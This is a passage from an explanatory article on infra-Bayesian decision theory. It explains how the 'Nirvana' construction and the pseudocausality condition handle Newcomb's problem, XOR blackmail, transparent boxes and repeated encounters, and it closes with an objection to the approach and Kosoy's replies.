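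An infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, the hypothesis that every even-numbered digit in a sequence is 0 leaves the odd-numbered digits open. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered digits are always 0. Like the agent that Aryal and colleagues tested, an infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst case. The worst case here is the policy's lowest expected utility across the set.

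Maximising worst-case expected utility over a set of distributions is the same as playing against an opponent who may pick any distribution in the set. Infra-Bayesians call this opponent Murphy. Murphy exists only in the calculation, so the agent doesn't have to believe that the predictor wishes her harm.

If the hypothesis allowed either forecast with either choice, we would be back at the table above, and the agent would take both boxes. The hypothesis therefore has to express the fact that the forecast is right. *Belief functions and decision theory* does this with an imaginary event called Nirvana, which is infinitely good for the agent and ends the history. The construction has three steps:

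1. For each policy the agent might have, describe an environment in which the predictor has forecast that policy and acted on the forecast.
2. Add a rule to each environment that sends the agent to Nirvana as soon as she does something the forecast policy would not do.
3. Let the opponent choose the environment that is worst for the agent's actual policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the results are as follows.

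| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The opponent wants the agent to do badly, so it never chooses a cell that contains Nirvana. Its best option is always the correct forecast, so the agent does best by taking one box. Because the opponent responds to her policy, the outcome is the same as in the game where she moves first and commits to a policy.

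Only one of the two Nirvana cells makes a difference. The opponent would already avoid the cell where a two-boxer finds the box full, because the two-boxer gets $1,001,000 there. The other cell, where a one-boxer finds the box empty, previously had a payoff of $0, which made one-boxing look bad.

Kosoy argues that the agent can safely believe in Nirvana, because nothing she sees will contradict it. If the predictor is always right, she will never be in a situation where she should have gone to Nirvana but didn't.

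The construction also works for a predictor that makes mistakes, as long as we put the mistakes into the environment. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's policy but puts the wrong contents in the box 1% of the time. The worst-case expected payoff is then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as against a predictor that always follows a 99% accurate signal. A player with the accuracy payoff might dismiss an unexpected signal as an error, but this opponent can't, because the environments fix how the contents depend on the forecast.

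*Belief functions and decision theory* considers only agents who never randomise. Its model therefore doesn't cover the third line of Nozick's rule, which concerns people who let a random event decide for them.

### Exposing a wrong forecast

The opponent avoids a wrong forecast only if the agent might expose it by acting differently. The construction therefore reproduces the original problem only if the agent's actions have some chance of exposing each wrong forecast that matters. This condition is called pseudocausality.

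To state it formally, let a history be a complete record of what the agent sees and does. Let *D*(*π*) be the probability distribution over histories that results when the agent follows policy *π* and the predictor correctly forecasts it. The problem is pseudocausal if the following holds for any two policies *π* and *π*′:

if every history with positive probability under *D*(*π*) is consistent with *π*′, then *D*(*π*′) = *D*(*π*).

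Suppose that the agent follows *π*′ and the opponent wrongly forecasts *π*. If the first part of the condition holds, she will never do anything to show that the forecast was wrong. The second part then guarantees that the mistake makes no difference, because a correct forecast would have led to the same results. (In *Belief functions and decision theory*, each policy has a set of distributions, and the condition requires any such distribution for *π* to be in the set for *π*′ as well.)

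Newcomb's problem meets the condition because a one-boxer and a two-boxer never have the same history. Counterfactual mugging also meets it, because there is a 50% chance that Omega asks for the money, and the agent's response would then expose a wrong forecast. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays.

A problem called XOR blackmail shows that the chance of exposure can be small. There is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether it has them and can predict what she will do. He writes to ask for $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

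- there are no termites, and she will pay
- there are termites, and she will not pay

An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that she has no termites. But paying doesn't protect the house. An agent with a policy of paying gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $10,990 on average, while one with a policy of refusing loses $10,000.

If the blackmailer wrongly expected a refuser to pay, he would write to her whenever there were no termites, and her refusal would expose the mistake 99% of the time. If he wrongly expected a payer to refuse, he would write only when there were termites, and her payment would expose the mistake 1% of the time. Because Nirvana is infinitely good, even that 1% chance is enough to make the opponent forecast correctly. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the average outcomes of paying and refusing, and refuses. She therefore disagrees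 with the evidential agent here, although both take one box in Newcomb's problem.

### When both boxes are transparent

Now suppose both boxes are transparent. A perfect predictor fills the large box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Her policy has to specify what she would do whether the large box is full or empty.

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Payoff with a correct forecast | Worst case with Nirvana |
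|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes one | Takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | $0 | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The opponent can forecast that the agent in the second row always takes both boxes, and so show her an empty box. She then takes both, as forecast. The forecast was wrong about what she would do with a full box, but she never sees one, so she can't expose the mistake or reach Nirvana.

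Her willingness to leave the small box behind therefore earns her nothing extra in the worst case. The theory doesn't require her to take both boxes if she sees a full one, but it gives her no reason not to. The problem violates the formal condition because she can follow her policy, see an empty box and take both, even though a correct forecast would have led to a full box.

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure if the driver is a perfect predictor. If he wrongly forecasts that the traveller won't pay, he leaves her in the desert, where she cannot prove him wrong.

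A small change to the transparent boxes removes the difficulty. Suppose the predictor instead leaves the large box empty if and only if it forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. If her policy is to take only the large box when it is empty, the opponent can't show her an empty box, because her choice would prove the forecast wrong. She therefore sees a full box and can take both, for $1,001,000.

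This version doesn't meet the strict condition above, but it meets a weaker one, which requires a best policy *π*\* such that *π* is also a best policy whenever every possible history under *D*(*π*) is consistent with *π*\*. So the opponent may be able to make some wrong forecasts without being exposed, but none that would hurt an agent who follows *π*\*.

### Giving the agent a chance to expose the mistake

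Adding noise is one way to repair the original transparent problem. If the predictor sometimes fills the box for people it expects to take both boxes, an agent who would take only the full box has a chance to prove the predictor wrong.

The noise can also come from the agent. *Belief functions and decision theory* describes a case in which a coin occasionally makes her do the opposite of what she intended, and the predictor takes the coin into account. Suppose she intends to take one box if it is full, but the predictor thinks she intends to take both. When the coin will reverse her action, the predictor expects her to take only one box, so it fills the box. She then sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which shows that the predictor was wrong about her intention.

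In the interview, Filan wondered how acting randomly could help an agent who always saw an empty box. It helps only because, in this model, the coin affects what the predictor puts in the box. If the agent's hand slipped after the box had been left empty, that would not show what she would have done with a full one. Kosoy thinks the repair works, although the unintended actions make the agent do slightly worse. She calls the repair "a little hacky", but notes that learning algorithms often need to try random actions anyway.

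Another repair gives the agent an infinitesimal chance of seeing the full box, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If we treat even this chance of Nirvana as infinitely good, the opponent again forecasts correctly. Kosoy says this complicates the mathematics a lot.

We could also accept the failure and call the problem unfair. On this view, a fair environment may punish the agent for what she will do, or for what she would have done if a coin had landed differently, but not for what she would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. Kosoy is unsure whether this is the right standard of fairness. One argument for it is that a learning agent should abandon a hypothesis when she sees something it ruled out, so it would be odd to require her to keep following the policy it recommended. But an agent who could choose her policy before the predictor acted would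 still want to be someone who takes only the full box.

Finally, we could drop the opponent's choice of forecast. *Belief functions and decision theory* also allows hypotheses that list what happens to an agent with each policy. For the transparent boxes, this list is the third column of the table, and it favours one-boxing on a full box. But we get the list just by applying the predictor's response rule to each policy, so the opponent no longer helps to explain the predictor's behaviour.

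### How good does Nirvana have to be?

The value of Nirvana matters when a wrong forecast is unlikely to be exposed. Suppose the predictor in the transparent problem fills the large box 1% of the time for people it expects to take both boxes. Consider again the agent who takes only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If the opponent forecasts that she always takes both, she has a 1% chance of reaching Nirvana.

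If Nirvana is infinitely good, so is a 1% chance of it. The opponent therefore forecasts correctly, and her worst case is $1,000,000. Any chance above zero would have the same effect. But if Nirvana is worth a finite amount *N*, the wrong forecast gives her an average of

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × *N*.

The opponent avoids it only if this is more than $1,000,000, so *N* has to be above about $99.9 million.

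Infra-Bayesians often scale utility from 0 to 1 and give Nirvana a value of 1, which makes it no better than the best ordinary outcome. *Belief functions and decision theory* describes this version as mathematically cleaner, because an infinite value requires awkward exceptions throughout the theory. But a value of 1 prevents a wrong forecast only if the situation the predictor forecasts is neither too unlikely nor too far in the future.

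A later, "fuzzy" version of infra-Bayesianism gets the value of 1 without Nirvana. It allows the probabilities of what happens next to add up to less than 1, and treats the missing part as the probability of a contradiction. If the agent departs from the forecast policy, those probabilities add up to 0. The version is called fuzzy because a probability distribution can belong to a hypothesis to some degree between 0 and 1.

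The opponent now tries to maximise the agent's expected loss, where a loss of 0 is the best possible result and a loss of 1 is the worst. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts as the best possible result. This makes the opponent forecast correctly in Newcomb's problem, because a wrong forecast about a one-boxer would count as giving her the best possible result, $1,001,000, for certain, instead of the $1,000,000 she gets from a correct forecast.

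In the noisy transparent problem, it isn't enough if the agent meets the predictor only once. If the opponent forecasts that she always takes both boxes, she gets $1,000 with probability 0.99 and the equivalent of $1,001,000 with probability 0.01, which averages $11,000. Someone who actually always takes both boxes gets the same average, because she finds a full box 1% of the time and takes everything.

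Repetition breaks the tie because, under the fuzzy theory, a contradiction in any round gives the whole series the best possible result. The opponent therefore risks more by forecasting wrongly in many rounds. We can calculate the agent's worst-case average per round by letting the opponent choose how many wrong forecasts to make.

| Number of rounds | Takes only a full box, but both if it is empty | Always takes both |
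|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $20,900 | $11,000 |
| 100 | about $635,000 | $11,000 |
| 1,000 | about $964,000 | $11,000 |
| 10,000 | about $997,000 | $11,000 |

In a series of 1,000 rounds, the opponent does best to forecast wrongly about 100 times. Each wrong forecast removes 1% of the remaining probability, so after a few hundred almost none would be left to count against the agent. The harm from 100 bad rounds also matters less in a longer series.

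A theorem in the fuzzy theory generalises this result to every repeated problem that meets the weaker condition. Suppose the series never ends and the agent gives each round a constant fraction of the weight of the round before. As this fraction approaches 1, so that she cares almost equally about every round, the highest payoff she can guarantee approaches the best average she could get from a predictor that always forecasts correctly. Policies that become optimal against the opponent also become optimal in the original problem.

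The proof follows the same reasoning as the example. Under the weaker condition, every wrong forecast that harms an agent with the right policy also removes at least a fixed share of the probability. The opponent can therefore make only a limited number of harmful forecasts, which have little effect over a long enough series. The theorem does not apply to the transparent problem with a perfect predictor, because a wrong forecast there removes no probability and the opponent can repeat it in every round.

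### Does the trick only delete the unwanted cases?

One reader of this work objected that Nirvana doesn't explain anything. We want to ignore wrong forecasts, so we give them an enormous value, which makes a pessimistic agent ignore them, just as if we had deleted them by hand. On this view, the theory recommends one-boxing only because we removed the cases that favour two-boxing, and its failure with transparent boxes shows that it contains no deeper account of the problem.

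Kosoy concedes that the idea was "ad hoc" when she first introduced it, but later work on belief functions gave it a more natural basis. There, a hypothesis describes complete histories, including the agent's own acts. To evaluate an act, we keep only the histories in which the agent performs it. If the agent takes one box in every history the hypothesis allows, and we evaluate taking both, no histories remain, so the opponent has to choose the worst member of an empty set.

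By the usual mathematical convention, the minimum of an empty set is the highest value available, which is infinity if utilities have no upper limit and 1 if they run from 0 to 1. This is because adding members to a set can lower its minimum but never raise it, so the empty set should have a minimum at least as high as any other set's. The general rule for evaluating acts therefore gives an impossible act Nirvana's value without a separate assumption.

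*Belief functions and decision theory* also proves that we can add Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis to get a set of ordinary environments that respond to the agent's acts, and then remove it to recover the original hypothesis. This partly supports the objection, since we can cross out the wrong forecasts instead of using Nirvana. But the version with Nirvana has a practical advantage, because ordinary learning methods also work with environments that respond to one act at a time.

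These answers explain where the maximal value comes from, but they are unlikely to persuade a two-boxer. The two-boxer's dominance argument depends on the two cells of the payoff table in which the forecast is wrong. Under the infra-Bayesian hypothesis both cells are contradictions, so the hypothesis assumes the one-boxer's counterfactuals, much as the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium does.

The assumption is easier to defend for an agent who learns from repeated encounters. If she has tried both options many times and never seen a wrong forecast, the hypothesis that wrong forecasts are impossible fits everything she has observed. She can use this hypothesis without knowing what the predictor wants, or even whether the predictor waits to see her choice.
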